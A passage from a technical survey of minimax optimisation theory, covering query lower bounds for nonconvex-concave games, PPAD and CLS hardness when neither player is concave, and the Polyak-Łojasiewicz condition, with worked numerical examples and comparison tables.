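which two groups proved in 2021. Known algorithms match it up to logarithmic factors, as Pan and Li (2026) recall in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-PŁ Minimax Optimization*. Their own result is that √κ becomes κ under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, a weaker requirement that does not imply concavity.

**Concave games, optimisation stationarity.** Without strong concavity, the diameter D of Y limits the block size N. For gradients of size ε in an L-smooth game, a is of order ε/L, so the best reply has length of order Nε/L. The reply fits in Y only if N is at most of order LD/ε. Multiplying this limit by the number of links gives a lower bound of order L²DΔ/ε³ queries. Wu and colleagues also confine the a's and b's to a small ball, so that the best replies in all the blocks together still fit in Y. They note that letting μ tend to zero in the older strongly concave games would not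 be enough, because the best replies could then leave Y.

**Concave games, game stationarity.** The same game is easy if the goal is only a game-stationary pair. If the first two coordinates of x have suitable values of order ε/L and everything else, including all of y, is zero, then the gradient in x is zero and the gradient in y has norm of order ε/√N. The y-player's best reply may be a distance of order D away, but game stationarity does not require y to be near it.

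Pan and colleagues therefore constructed a different game for this case. Coordinates of x and y alternate within each block, and an extra nonnegative y-coordinate multiplies the terms that connect the blocks. Each block's length is only of order √(LD/ε). Much longer blocks could not force more queries, because for this goal dual perturbation can make the game strongly concave with κ of order LD/ε. The total number of queries needed is of order L^{3/2}D^{1/2}Δ/ε^{5/2}.

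These expressions hold for small ε. Pan and colleagues also give the optimal number of queries for all values of the constants, up to a fixed numerical factor. For optimisation stationarity it is

(LΔ/ε²)(1 + LD/ε) if ε < √(8LΔ/3),

and zero otherwise, because the starting point is then already stationary. For game stationarity it is

√[(1 + LΔ/ε²)(1 + LD/ε)(1 + LΔ/ε² + LD/ε)].

With L = D = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the first formula gives about a million queries and the second about 100,000. Both games have about 10,000 links in x, but their blocks have about 100 coordinates in the first case and 10 in the second. Reducing ε to 0.001 increases the ratio between the two query counts from 10 to about 32.

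Game stationarity sometimes takes more queries to reach than optimisation stationarity. If the starting x already minimises Φ, then Δ = 0 and optimisation stationarity takes no queries. Finding a game-stationary pair can still take order LD/ε queries, because the method also has to find a suitable y.

### Methods that do not respect zeros

A method that starts with random values in every coordinate is not zero-respecting, so the argument above does not apply to it. Zhang, Xu and So prove both rates for concave games, but only for zero-respecting methods with projections. Pan and colleagues' bounds cover every deterministic method that uses first-order queries.

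Their proof uses the fact that a deterministic method's next query depends only on the answers it has received. Someone who knows the method can therefore choose the game's axes so that the next direction in the chain is always perpendicular to everything the method has queried. Pan and colleagues add spare coordinates to x and y so that such directions exist, and then rotate the game. Each method gets its own hard game, with the same smoothness, diameter and initial gap.

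This argument is harder to apply to a method that makes random choices, because nobody can predict its queries. Wu and colleagues leave open whether their bounds extend to arbitrary randomised methods.

### Noisy gradients

For gradients estimated from random batches, the standard model assumes that the estimates are right on average and have variance at most σ². Wu and colleagues use the allowed variance to slow progress along the chain. When a query is about to uncover the next y-coordinate in a block, the oracle returns that entry of the gradient divided by p with probability p, and returns zero otherwise. The estimate is still right on average, but uncovering the coordinate now takes an expected 1/p queries. Only the first y-coordinate of each block is exempt.

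How small p can be depends on the size of the hidden entry. Wu and colleagues replace the squared differences between neighbouring y's with functions that grow only linearly when the difference is large. This leaves Φ unchanged and keeps the entry below order ε/√N. The variance is then about ε²/(Np), so p can be as small as order ε²/(Nσ²). With N of order LD/ε, the total becomes

(LΔ/ε²) · N · (Nσ²/ε²) = L³D²Δσ²/ε⁶.

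If all the constants are 1 and ε = 0.01, the chain has about a million coordinates and each takes about a million queries to uncover, so the total is about 10¹² queries. The algorithm SAPD+ attains the 1/ε⁶ rate, so the rate is optimal for zero-respecting methods.

For strongly concave games, the best lower bound before 2026 grew like κ^{1/3}/ε⁴, while the best algorithms needed κ/ε⁴. Zhang, Wu and Yang closed this gap by proving a lower bound of κLΔσ²/ε⁴. Their game is

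f(x, y) = αH(βy) − (ν/2)‖y − γx‖²,

where H is Carmon and colleagues' chain. The nonconvex function is in the y-player's payoff, and the quadratic term is strong enough to make the whole payoff strongly concave in y. It also ties y to γx, with γ of order √κ. The slope of Φ is γ times the slope of the H term in y, so a slope of ε in Φ corresponds to only about ε/√κ in the gradient that the method sees. Detecting a signal that weak through noise of variance σ² takes about κσ²/ε² samples per link. Zhou (2026), in *Tight Stochastic Condition-Number Dependence in Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization*, independently proved the same dependence on κ.

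### What variance reduction can change

Variance reduction evaluates the gradient at two nearby points on the same random sample and uses the difference, in which most of the noise cancels. It requires mean-squared smoothness, which means that if two points are a distance d apart, the root-mean-square difference between their sample gradients is at most L̄d. In ordinary nonconvex minimisation, variance reduction lowers the number of queries from order 1/ε⁴ to order 1/ε³.

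It also helps in strongly concave games. Zhang, Wu and Yang show that the lower bound falls from κLΔσ²/ε⁴ to κ^{3/2}L̄Δσ/ε³ once σ/ε exceeds √κ, and the VR-SPDE algorithm matches the new bound in κ and ε. With κ = 100, ε = 0.01 and the other constants equal to 1, the bound drops from 10¹⁰ to 10⁹ queries.

Song and Xu (2026) proved in *Lower Bounds for Stochastic First-Order Algorithms with Variance Reduction* that the 1/ε⁶ rate remains for games that are merely concave. In their model, a method may query any finite number of points on the same sample if it chooses them all before receiving any answers. Each block has only two y-coordinates, and a coin toss determines whether the connection between them appears in the gradient. All queries on one sample share the toss, so a larger batch does not improve the chance of uncovering the next coordinate.

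The strongly concave formulas suggest why. In that case, variance reduction lowers the query count by a factor of about σ/(ε√κ). For optimisation stationarity, a merely concave game is about as hard as a strongly concave one with √κ = LD/ε. Substituting this gives a factor of σ/(LD), so the saving does not grow as ε shrinks, and there is none unless σ exceeds LD. Song and Xu's theorem covers noise up to σ = L̄D/4.

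The following table lists the lower bounds for small ε. The last column evaluates each bound at κ = 100 and ε = 0.01, with every other constant set to 1 and numerical factors ignored. Known algorithms match the dependence on κ and ε in every row, in some cases up to logarithmic factors.

| Game and goal | Queries needed | Methods covered | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concave, exact gradients, optimisation-stationary | L²DΔ/ε³ | Arbitrary deterministic (Pan and colleagues); zero-respecting (Wu and colleagues; Zhang, Xu and So) | 10⁶ |
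| Concave, exact gradients, game-stationary | L^{3/2}D^{1/2}Δ/ε^{5/2} | Arbitrary deterministic (Pan and colleagues); zero-respecting (Zhang, Xu and So) | 10⁵ |
| Concave, noisy gradients, optimisation-stationary | L³D²Δσ²/ε⁶ | Zero-respecting (Wu and colleagues) | 10¹² |
| The same, with variance reduction | L³D²Δσ²/ε⁶ | Zero-respecting (Song and Xu) | 10¹² |
| Strongly concave, exact gradients | √κ·LΔ/ε² | Zero-respecting (two groups, 2021) | 10⁵ |
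| Strongly concave, noisy gradients | κLΔσ²/ε⁴ | Zero-respecting (Zhang, Wu and Yang; Zhou) | 10¹⁰ |
| The same, with variance reduction | κ^{3/2}L̄Δσ/ε³ | Zero-respecting (Zhang, Wu and Yang; Song and Xu) | 10⁹ |

### Reading worst-case counts

The example counts show how the rates compare, but they are not guarantees. The proofs are designed to get the powers of ε right, and they lose large constant factors. With L = D = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, Pan and colleagues' proof for optimisation stationarity gives a lower bound of at most about two dozen queries, although the rate without its constants gives a million.

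The hard games also have very many coordinates. In the deterministic constructions, each query uncovers one coordinate, so forcing a million queries requires at least a million coordinates. Zhang, Wu and Yang leave open whether comparable bounds hold in a fixed or low dimension. Neural networks often have more than a million parameters, but there is no particular reason for those parameters to form a chain in which each one stays hidden until the previous one has moved.

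In some applications y has too few coordinates for the long blocks. If a model is trained on the worst of ten hospitals, for example, y has ten coordinates, so neither the 1/ε³ nor the 1/ε^{2.5} construction applies. The lower bound of order 1/ε² from ordinary minimisation still applies, because the network weights x can have as many coordinates as the chain requires. Smoothed GDA reaches that rate on this problem under the extra conditions on ties between groups.

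In all these bounds, one query evaluates both partial gradients, even though one may take much less computation than the other. Wu and colleagues' game has only about 1/ε² links in x, and a method uses most of its queries to cross the y-blocks. They suggest that a method might need only order 1/ε² gradients in x and order 1/ε³ in y, or order 1/ε² in x and 1/ε⁶ in y with noise. The best known algorithms use the same order of gradients in x as in y.

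## What is provably hard when neither player has convexity

Finding even a game-stationary pair can take exponentially many queries when f is neither convex in x nor concave in y, whereas polynomially many are enough when f is concave in y. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) proved the exponential lower bound for players who share a constraint. In 2026 several groups extended it to players who choose independently, and then to much simpler functions.

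### Stationary pairs always exist

Hardness proofs usually state game stationarity in terms of possible gains. A pair (x, y) qualifies if

∇_x f(x, y)·(x − x′) ≤ ε and ∇_y f(x, y)·(y′ − y) ≤ ε for all x′ in X and y′ in Y.

The gradient condition used when one player is concave implies this condition, up to a factor of the diameter, so lower bounds for this condition also apply to the gradient condition.

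Every smooth f on X × Y, with X and Y compact and convex, has a pair (x, y) at which neither player has a first-order improvement. One step of projected gradient descent-ascent (GDA) is a continuous map from X × Y to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed point theorem it leaves some pair unchanged, and any unchanged pair has this property.

Daskalakis and colleagues ask for a pair from which neither player can gain ε by moving a distance of at most r. If r < ε/G, every pair qualifies, because f cannot change by ε over such a short distance. If r < √(2ε/L), a solution always exists, and finding one is computationally equivalent to finding a fixed point of GDA. If r is comparable to the diameter of the sets, there may be no solution, and deciding whether there is one is NP-hard even for a constant ε. For example, with G = L = 1 and ε = 0.01, every pair qualifies for r below 0.01, and a solution always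 exists for r below about 0.14.

### PPAD, PLS and CLS

If a problem always has a solution and solutions are easy to check, it cannot be NP-hard unless NP = co-NP, which most researchers doubt. Theorists therefore judge the difficulty of such problems by comparing them with one another.

End-of-the-Line is the reference problem for the class PPAD. It concerns a directed graph with 2ⁿ vertices, each with at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of separate lines and loops. Two small circuits compute the next and previous vertices for any given vertex. The task is to find an end of a line other than one known starting point. Such an end must exist because the line that begins at the known vertex has to stop somewhere, but if n = 100, that line may pass through 10³⁰ vertices first.

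PPAD contains every search problem that translates into End-of-the-Line in polynomial time. A problem is PPAD-hard if End-of-the-Line translates into it in polynomial time, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Finding approximate Brouwer fixed points and computing Nash equilibria of two-player games that are not zero-sum are both PPAD-complete. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for any PPAD-complete problem.

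PLS is the class of local search problems, in which a circuit assigns each of 2ⁿ options a value and a proposed next option, and the task is to find an option whose proposed successor is no better. CLS (continuous local search) contains problems with a continuous map and a quantity that the map keeps lowering. In *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020) proved that CLS is exactly the set of problems in both PPAD and PLS. They also proved that finding a point where gradient descent stops, for a function of two variables on a square, is as hard as any problem in CLS. With an efficient algorithm for this task, anyone who faced one problem from PPAD and another from PLS could quickly solve at least one of the two, but could not choose which.

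The CLS-hardness of gradient descent applies only at extreme precision. Gradient descent reaches accuracy ε in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε, so CLS-hardness can rule out only algorithms whose running time is polynomial in log(1/ε), the number of correct digits. For minimax games, PPAD-hardness holds even when 1/ε is polynomial in the dimension.

### Why minimisation has a potential and GDA does not

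With small enough steps, gradient descent always lowers the function f, so the value of f is a potential, a quantity that moves in only one direction. But in a minimax game, the y-player raises f after the x-player lowers it.

Players who take turns choosing best replies can cycle, as they do for f(x, y) = xy on [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. Starting from (1, 1), the x-player moves to −1, which lowers f from 1 to −1. The y-player then moves to −1, which raises f back to 1. Next x returns to 1, then y returns to 1, and the players are back at the start after four improving moves. This could not happen if both players were minimising the same function, because each improving move would lower it.

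Daskalakis and colleagues explain how this difference affects hardness proofs. These proofs hide a solution at the end of a long line. They must turn the line into a path of improving moves, and a small circuit must be able to compute f at any point on that path. In minimisation, f must keep falling along the path, so its value at a point depends on the point's distance from the start, which generally cannot be computed without following the line. In a game, f can alternately rise and fall, so the same few values can repeat along the whole path.

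### Reading a circuit and asking for values

Hardness results for games come in two forms. In the white-box model, the algorithm receives a circuit or program that computes f and its gradient, and may analyse it in any way. A PPAD-hardness proof in this model rules out polynomial-time algorithms unless PPAD = P. In the black-box model, the algorithm can only query f and its gradient at chosen points. Lower bounds on the number of queries need no unproven assumption and hold even if the algorithm has unlimited computation between queries.

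Neither form of hardness implies the other. If f is a quadratic polynomial in 2d variables, its gradient is affine, so 2d + 1 gradient queries reveal every coefficient except the constant, which doesn't affect the players' choices. Quadratic games therefore cannot have an exponential lower bound on queries, although the computation after the queries may still be intractable.

### Players who share a constraint

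Daskalakis and colleagues assumed that the pair (x, y) must lie in a polytope that need not be a product X × Y, so one player's allowed choices can depend on the other's. They proved that finding a stationary pair is then PPAD-complete, even if G, L and 1/ε are polynomial in the dimension d. They also proved that any algorithm in the black-box model needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of d, G, L and 1/ε.

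A simplified version shows what the shared constraint does. Let M be a continuous map from [0, 1]^d to itself whose fixed points are hard to find, and let

f(x, y) = (x − M(x))·(x − y), where |x_i − y_i| may not exceed a small width w.

Since x and y are close, the gradient in x is approximately x − M(x), and the gradient in y is exactly M(x) − x. The x-player moves against its gradient and the y-player along its own, so both move towards M(x). In each coordinate, the player that is behind can always overtake the other. Both players therefore stop only at an approximate fixed point of M, where M(x) ≈ x.

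This f is linear in y, so the game is nonconvex-concave, and polynomially many queries would suffice if the constraints were independent. The shared constraint can therefore make even a game with one concave player exponentially hard. But in GANs and adversarial training, the players' choices do not restrict each other, so the result did not settle how hard those problems are.

### The February 2026 reduction

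Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) settled the white-box case for independent players in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*. They proved that finding an ε-game-stationary pair on [0, 1]^d × [0, 1]^d is PPAD-hard even if 1/ε, G, L and the largest value of |f| are all polynomial in d.

Earlier proofs for general games often rely on imitation, in which one player gains by copying the other. In a zero-sum game, if y gains by copying x, then x gains by moving away from y. Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore use the distance between x and y to encode information.

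**The circuit.** The proof starts from PureCircuit, a PPAD-complete problem about a network of nodes, each of which has the value 0, 1 or "undefined". There are two kinds of gate:

- A NOR gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 0, and 0 if either input is 1. In all other cases any output is allowed.
- A PURIFY gate copies an input of 0 or 1 to both of its outputs. If the input is undefined, at least one output must still be 0 or 1.

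The wires can form loops, so the values cannot be computed one after another. Without PURIFY gates, leaving every node undefined would be a solution.

**Gates encoded in (x − y)².** Each node q has its own variables x^q and y^q, and its value is 0 if the squared distance ‖x^q − y^q‖² is small and 1 if it is large. A smooth function s_q computes the value q should have from the distances at the inputs of its gate. The payoff contains the term s_q·H_q, where H_q depends only on q's own variables. This term is 0 when s_q = 0 and equals H_q when s_q = 1.

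The proof relies on a term k(x − y)². If k > 0, the x-player gains by moving towards y, and if k < 0, the y-player gains by moving towards x. The player who gains by moving closer can always reach the other, so every stationary pair has x = y. The other player would gain by moving away, but its gradient there is zero, as on the diagonal of the running example −(x − y)². If the remaining terms change each partial derivative by at most b, every stationary pair still has |x − y| ≤ b/(2|k|).

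The distance at q also enters the gates that take q as an input. Changing x^q or y^q therefore changes the payoff at those nodes, which adds unwanted forces on q's two players. A term Δ_q‖x^q − y^q‖² would produce the same forces if Δ_q were a constant. Nobody knows Δ_q in advance, because it depends on the solution.

**Using copies to cancel the error.** Bernasconi and Castiglioni give each node n copies of its variables and add the term M_i‖x_i − y_i‖² to copy i. The M_i form an evenly spaced grid around zero, with spacing δ. The total coefficient in copy i is M_i + Δ_q, so the unwanted force nearly cancels in copies where M_i is close to −Δ_q.

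This works only if −Δ_q lies within the range of the grid. Adding copies widens the grid, but it also adds terms to H_q, which might increase Δ_q just as fast. But the distance between the players in copy i is at most of order 1/|M_i + Δ_q|, so the sum of these distances grows only like log n, while the range of the grid grows like n. With spacing 1 and a million copies, for example, the guesses run from about −500,000 to 500,000, but the reciprocals add up to less than 30. For large enough n, at least 1/δ copies therefore satisfy |M_i + Δ_q| ≤ 1.

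**Failures hidden in a second hard problem.** If s_q = 0, almost all the copies have x_i ≈ y_i, so the node correctly has the value 0. If s_q = 1, the term H_q should keep the players apart in the copies with good guesses. No choice of H_q can guarantee this, because by Brouwer's theorem, any smooth H_q that is zero whenever x = y has a stationary pair with x = y.

The solution is to make those unwanted pairs hard to find. With x as the minimising player, the term is

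H_q = Σ_i (Dy_i + c)·(x_i − y_i),

where D is an m × m matrix and c is a vector. When x_i and y_i are close together, this term pushes both in the direction −(Dy_i + c). They can rest together only at a point z where the walls of the cube block this push, which means that (Dz + c)·(z′ − z) is at least approximately zero for every z′ in the cube. Finding such a z is a linear variational inequality, and this problem is PPAD-complete too.

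Every stationary pair therefore solves one of two hard problems. If x_i and y_i stay close together in some copy with a good guess while s_q = 1, that copy contains a solution to the variational inequality. If this never happens, the players are far enough apart in at least 1/δ copies to give the node the value 1, so all the gates work and the distances solve PureCircuit. Both problems come from the same End-of-the-Line instance, and a solution to either one gives a solution to that instance.

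The construction is polynomial in size but enormous, with more than 10¹⁹ copies of each node, and it uses an ε below 10⁻⁴². Such numbers are normal in proofs of this kind. The theorem still rules out a general polynomial-time algorithm, but it does not show that a game of practical size is hard at ε = 0.01.

### An unconditional bound on queries

The February proof does not give a query bound, because PureCircuit has no hidden part to query. Three months later, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, supplied one. They consider functions from [0, 1]^d × [0, 1]^d to [−1, 1] for which f and its gradient are both 1-Lipschitz. If ε is a suitably small inverse polynomial in d, any algorithm that finds an ε-game-stationary pair needs at least

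2^(d^c) queries in the worst case, for some constant c > 0.

Bernasconi and colleagues add a third kind of gate to the circuit, which outputs a black box's answer to a string of bits. The gate has to be correct only when all its inputs are 0 or 1. The query bound then follows from a theorem that Michael Hirsch, Christos Papadimitriou and Stephen Vavasis proved in 1989, which shows that finding a Brouwer fixed point can take exponentially many queries. Bernasconi and colleagues also had to replace the second hard problem, a linear variational inequality, with a smooth fixed-point problem, because an algorithm can solve the linear variational inequality with polynomially many queries followed by a long computation.

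The bound still holds if each query also returns the second derivatives of f, or all derivatives up to any fixed order. It therefore rules out efficient general methods based on curvature as well as those based on gradients.

The constant c in the proof is tiny. The circuit problem with m nodes requires on the order of 2^(m^(1/3)) queries, and the game built from it has dimension of order m¹², so the exponent is of order d^(1/36). When d is one billion, d^(1/36) is less than 2. The number of queries actually needed may grow much faster than this bound.

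The theorem also does not rule out an algorithm whose number of queries is polynomial in d for any fixed accuracy ε, such as one that makes about d^(1/ε) queries.

### Quadratic payoffs

The circuits in these proofs produce complicated functions, but the problem is PPAD-hard even for quadratic polynomials, as two groups independently proved in June 2026. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves this for multilinear polynomials, which contain products of different variables but no squares. The result holds even when each variable appears in at most three terms and 1/ε is polynomial in d. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) also proves hardness for quadratic multilinear payoffs, using games between teams.

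A multilinear f is linear, and so both convex and concave, in every single coordinate. This is much weaker than being convex in the whole vector x. The product x₁x₂, for example, equals t² along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which is convex, and t(1 − t) along the line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), which is concave. The products that a multilinear quadratic contains determine how hard the game is:

| Products in f | Type of game | What an algorithm can find |
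|---|---|---|
| Only x_i y_j | Bilinear | An equilibrium, in polynomial time |
| x_i y_j and x_i x_k | Nonconvex-concave | A stationary pair, in time polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| x_i y_j, x_i x_k and y_j y_l | Neither convex nor concave | No stationary pair in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, unless PPAD = P |

Bernasconi and colleagues turn circuits into polynomials by using extra variables to simulate the gates. Suppose f contains the term u(3m − ‖x^q − y^q‖²), where the x-player chooses u between 0 and 1. To minimise f, that player sets u to 1 if the squared distance exceeds 3m and to 0 if it is smaller, so u acts as a switch. Further switches take these values as inputs and compute the NOR and PURIFY gates. Their coefficients are so much smaller that they barely affect the earlier switches.

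This gives a polynomial of degree 3. A cubic game may have only irrational stationary pairs, whereas a quadratic one always has a rational pair, so a translation from cubic to quadratic can preserve solutions only approximately. The translation replaces a term θ³ by

P(θ, z) = Σ_i (6i/m²)(θ − i/m) z_i, for i = 1, …, m (here m is the number of switches),

where the z_i are new variables of the y-player. That player sets z_i to 1 when θ is above i/m and to 0 when it is below. The slope of P in θ is then the sum of the active coefficients, which is close to 3θ², the slope of θ³. With m = 10 and θ = 0.55, the first five switches are on and the slope is 0.9, compared with 0.9075 for the cubic. Finally, copies of variables turn each square into a product of two different variables.

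### Teams that cannot coordinate

Multilinear payoffs also arise in games between two teams. Suppose each team member i independently picks the second of two actions with probability x_i. The probability that members 1 and 2 of a team both pick it is x₁x₂, so the expected payoff is multilinear. At an exact stationary pair, no individual can gain by changing their own probability, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the team game.

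Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and so as hard as computing Nash equilibria of general games, even with only two independent players on each side and 1/ε polynomial in the size of the game. With one player on each side, the game is an ordinary matrix game, which linear programming solves exactly. With several players against one, the problem is CLS-complete, with hardness only at exponentially small ε.

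Two teammates who could coordinate perfectly would act as a single player choosing a distribution over pairs of actions, so a game between two such teams would again be a matrix game. The hardness comes from requiring teammates to randomise independently.

### One variable for each player

All the 2026 results so far use a dimension that grows with the problem. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding an approximate fixed point of GDA is CLS-hard even in the smallest case, where x and y are single numbers in [0, 1]. In the black-box model, any deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/√ε queries to find a pair that one GDA step with step size 1 moves by at most ε. For pairs that satisfy the condition on possible gains, the same construction gives a lower bound of order 1/ε^(1/3).

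Minimisation in one variable is easy because bisection on the sign of the derivative gains one binary digit of precision per query. The difficulty therefore comes from the interaction between the players. For fixed L, a grid search over the square finds a GDA fixed point with order 1/ε² queries. This is compatible with CLS-hardness, which only rules out running times polynomial in log(1/ε), unless every problem in CLS has a polynomial-time algorithm.

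The proof starts from a version of End-of-the-Line in which a circuit also assigns every vertex a number that rises along each line. Kalavasis and colleagues place the vertices on the diagonal of a large square in the order of these numbers. Every arrow then becomes a path that goes right and up, and stationary pairs occur only near the line ends that solve the original problem. General PPAD problems have no such number, so it remains open whether the two-variable problem is PPAD-hard.

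### Changing the target

One response to these results is to look for a mixed equilibrium instead of a game-stationary pair, but the methods for finding one need an optimisation oracle or a starting point close to the solution.

**Local minimax points.** At a local minimax point, which Jin and colleagues defined for games where x moves first, y is a local maximum for the given x, and the x-player cannot gain from a small move once the y-player has made a small adjustment in reply. In their example,

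f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y²,

the origin is not a local equilibrium, because x can lower f by moving while y stays at 0. But if y then copies the move, f rises to 3x². The origin is therefore a local minimax point, and also the minimum of Φ(x) = 21x²/4. GDA with small steps converges to it if y moves sufficiently faster than x. Jin and colleagues proved more generally that, in the limit where y moves much faster, the stable limit points of GDA are exactly the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases.

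Local minimax points are not guaranteed to exist. For example, the function y² − 2xy has none on [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. If the y-player can reply with any y, the best x is 0, where y = 1 and y = −1 are equally good replies. But with y near 1, the x-player gains by increasing x, and the y-player's best reply is then to jump to −1, which is too large a change to count as a local adjustment. The hardness results also still apply, because game stationarity is a necessary condition for the standard local solutions, including local minimax points, as Bernasconi and colleagues note in their May paper.

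*Greedy Adversarial Equilibrium* (Mangoubi and Vishnoi, 2021) restricts the y-player to paths that start at its current position and along which f keeps rising at a minimum rate. The x-player then minimises the highest value of f that such paths can reach, instead of the global maximum Φ(x) = max_y f(x, y). If f is bounded and its second derivatives are Lipschitz, a solution always exists, and the paper's algorithm finds one in polynomial time.

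The drawback is a weaker guarantee for the x-player, because the solution protects against opponents who improve step by step but not against one who searches globally. For example, in the game f(x, y) = y² − 2xy, f is 0 at x = 0.5 and y = 1. An opponent who climbs step by step stays at y = 1, although jumping to y = −1 would raise f to 2.

In *Tractable Local Equilibria in Non-Concave Games*, Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) allow a solution to be a distribution over pairs of strategies, such as the pairs visited during a training run, and they restrict how players may deviate. Kalavasis and colleagues compare this kind of solution to correlated equilibrium, in which the players' random choices may depend on each other.

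A short calculation shows why some of these solutions are easy to find. Suppose the x-player uses gradient descent for T rounds with step size η and never reaches the boundary of X, which has diameter D. Each gradient is the corresponding movement divided by η, so the gradients add up to (x₁ − x_{T+1})/η. If the player had instead shifted every x_t by the same vector of length r, its average gain would have been at most

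rD/(ηT) + Lr²/2.

The first term vanishes as T grows, however nonconvex f is. With D = L = 1, r = η = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the bound is 0.0051. The same argument applies to the y-player, and it does not require the players to converge. For f(x, y) = xy, a long run that circles the origin qualifies because the gradients average to zero.

Such a solution provides neither a single good x nor independent mixtures for the two players. It also guarantees only that a player can't gain much by making the same small shift in every round. In the running example −(x − y)², staying at (0, 0) in every round qualifies because a shift of length r gains the x-player only r², even though moving to an endpoint would gain 1.

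## Gradient dominance in place of concavity

In a convex-concave game, a small gradient certifies that a player has little left to gain. Some nonconvex functions provide the same certificate. A function g with minimum value g\* satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition if, for some μ > 0 and every x,

½‖∇g(x)‖² ≥ μ(g(x) − g\*).

Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, the gradient can vanish only where g(x) = g\*, so every stationary point is a global minimum. Boris Polyak proposed the condition in 1963. In *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (2016), Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt showed that it is weaker than the main alternatives researchers had since proposed for proving fast convergence without strong convexity.

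### Fast descent on a nonconvex function

If g is L-smooth, a gradient step of size 1/L gives

g(x_{t+1}) ≤ g(x_t) − ‖∇g(x_t)‖²/(2L) ≤ g(x_t) − (μ/L)(g(x_t) − g\*).

Subtracting g\* from both ends leaves

g(x_{t+1}) − g\* ≤ (1 − 1/κ)(g(x_t) − g\*), with κ = L/μ.

The error shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step, which is called linear convergence. Reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 takes at most about 7κ steps.

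The function g(x) = x² + 3 sin² x is not convex, because its second derivative, 2 + 6 cos 2x, ranges from −4 to 8. But its slope, 2x + 3 sin 2x, is zero only at the minimum, x = 0, and direct calculation shows that g satisfies the PL condition with μ = 0.17. Gradient descent from x = 3 with step size 1/8 slows down near x = 2.2, where the slope falls to about 1.5, and then speeds up again. It reaches x = 0.02 after eight steps.

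For strongly convex functions, momentum reduces the number of steps from order κ to order √κ. Under PL alone, however, no deterministic first-order method can improve on gradient descent by more than a constant factor, according to a 2023 result reviewed in *Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds under α-Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (Masiha, Kiyavash and Thiran, 2026).

### PL for the maximising player only

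Suppose now that f is L-smooth, y is unconstrained, and the y-player's problem satisfies

½‖∇_y f(x, y)‖² ≥ μ(Φ(x) − f(x, y)) for all x and y,

with no condition on x. This is weaker than strong concavity, and the y-player may have many best replies. The value function Φ is still differentiable. To see why, let ŷ be a best reply to x, and move x to a point x′ at distance d. The gradient in y at ŷ was zero and is now at most Ld, so the PL condition gives

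f(x′, ŷ) ≤ Φ(x′) ≤ f(x′, ŷ) + L²d²/(2μ).

Φ therefore differs from the smooth function f(·, ŷ) only by a term of order d², and ∇Φ(x) = ∇_x f(x, ŷ). The argument works for any best reply ŷ, so all best replies give the same gradient. Φ cannot have kinks like the one in |x² − 1|, and ‖∇Φ(x)‖ ≤ ε can serve as an algorithm's target without the Moreau envelope.

Alternating GDA reaches this target in order κ²LΔ/ε² queries, and smoothed GDA, which ties x to a slowly moving centre, in order κLΔ/ε². In *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-PŁ Minimax Optimization*, Pan and Li proved that the second rate is optimal for deterministic first-order methods when κ is large and ε is small. Under strong concavity the optimal rate is √κ·LΔ/ε², up to logarithms. For κ = 10,000, L = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, ignoring numerical constants, the three counts are:

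- 10¹² queries for alternating GDA under PL
- 10⁸ for the best method under PL
- 10⁶ for the best method under strong concavity

Replacing strong concavity with PL thus makes this problem 100 times as expensive, even with the best algorithm for each.

The proof again hides each new coordinate of x behind a block of N coordinates of y. Let q be a smooth switch that is 0 up to 0 and 1 from 1 onwards, and let p be a wider switch that rises from 0 at −1 to 1 at 1. Within a block, before rescaling, the y-player's payoff is

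αq(y_N) − Σ_j ω_{j−1}(1 − q(y_{j−1})p(y_j)), with y₀ = 1,

minus a penalty for negative coordinates. The ω's are fixed weights, and α, which lies between 0 and 10, depends on the two neighbouring coordinates of x. The maximum is α, where every y_j is 1. Since q is flat at 0, the payoff does not respond to y_j while y_{j−1} is 0 and the later coordinates are 0 too. A method must therefore switch on y₁, y₂ and so on in order. The next coordinate of x affects only α, whose coefficient q(y_N) stays at zero until the method has crossed the whole block.

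At y = 0 the payoff can be up to about 13 below its maximum, yet after rescaling the squared gradient is only 9/(16N), all of it in y₁. The PL condition allows a gradient this small if μ is of order 1/N. Since L does not grow with N, the block can have about κ coordinates, compared with only about √κ for a strongly concave block. Pan and Li developed this construction with GPT-5.5 Pro and verified the lower bound in the proof-checking language Lean. They leave open the case of randomised methods.

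The comparison changes when gradients are noisy, because Zhou and others proved that the complexity then includes a factor of κ even for strongly concave games. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (2026) shows that, under one-sided PL, noisy GDA with a fixed ratio of step sizes does not attain the best possible rate.

### PL for both players

One-sided PL leads only to a stationary point of Φ, which may be a poor choice of x. Yang, Kiyavash and He (2020), in *Global Convergence and Variance-Reduced Optimization for a Class of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, obtained a global guarantee by assuming the condition for both players:

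½‖∇_x f(x, y)‖² ≥ μ_x(f(x, y) − h(y)),

½‖∇_y f(x, y)‖² ≥ μ_y(Φ(x) − f(x, y)).

Dividing by μ_x and μ_y and adding gives a bound on the duality gap:

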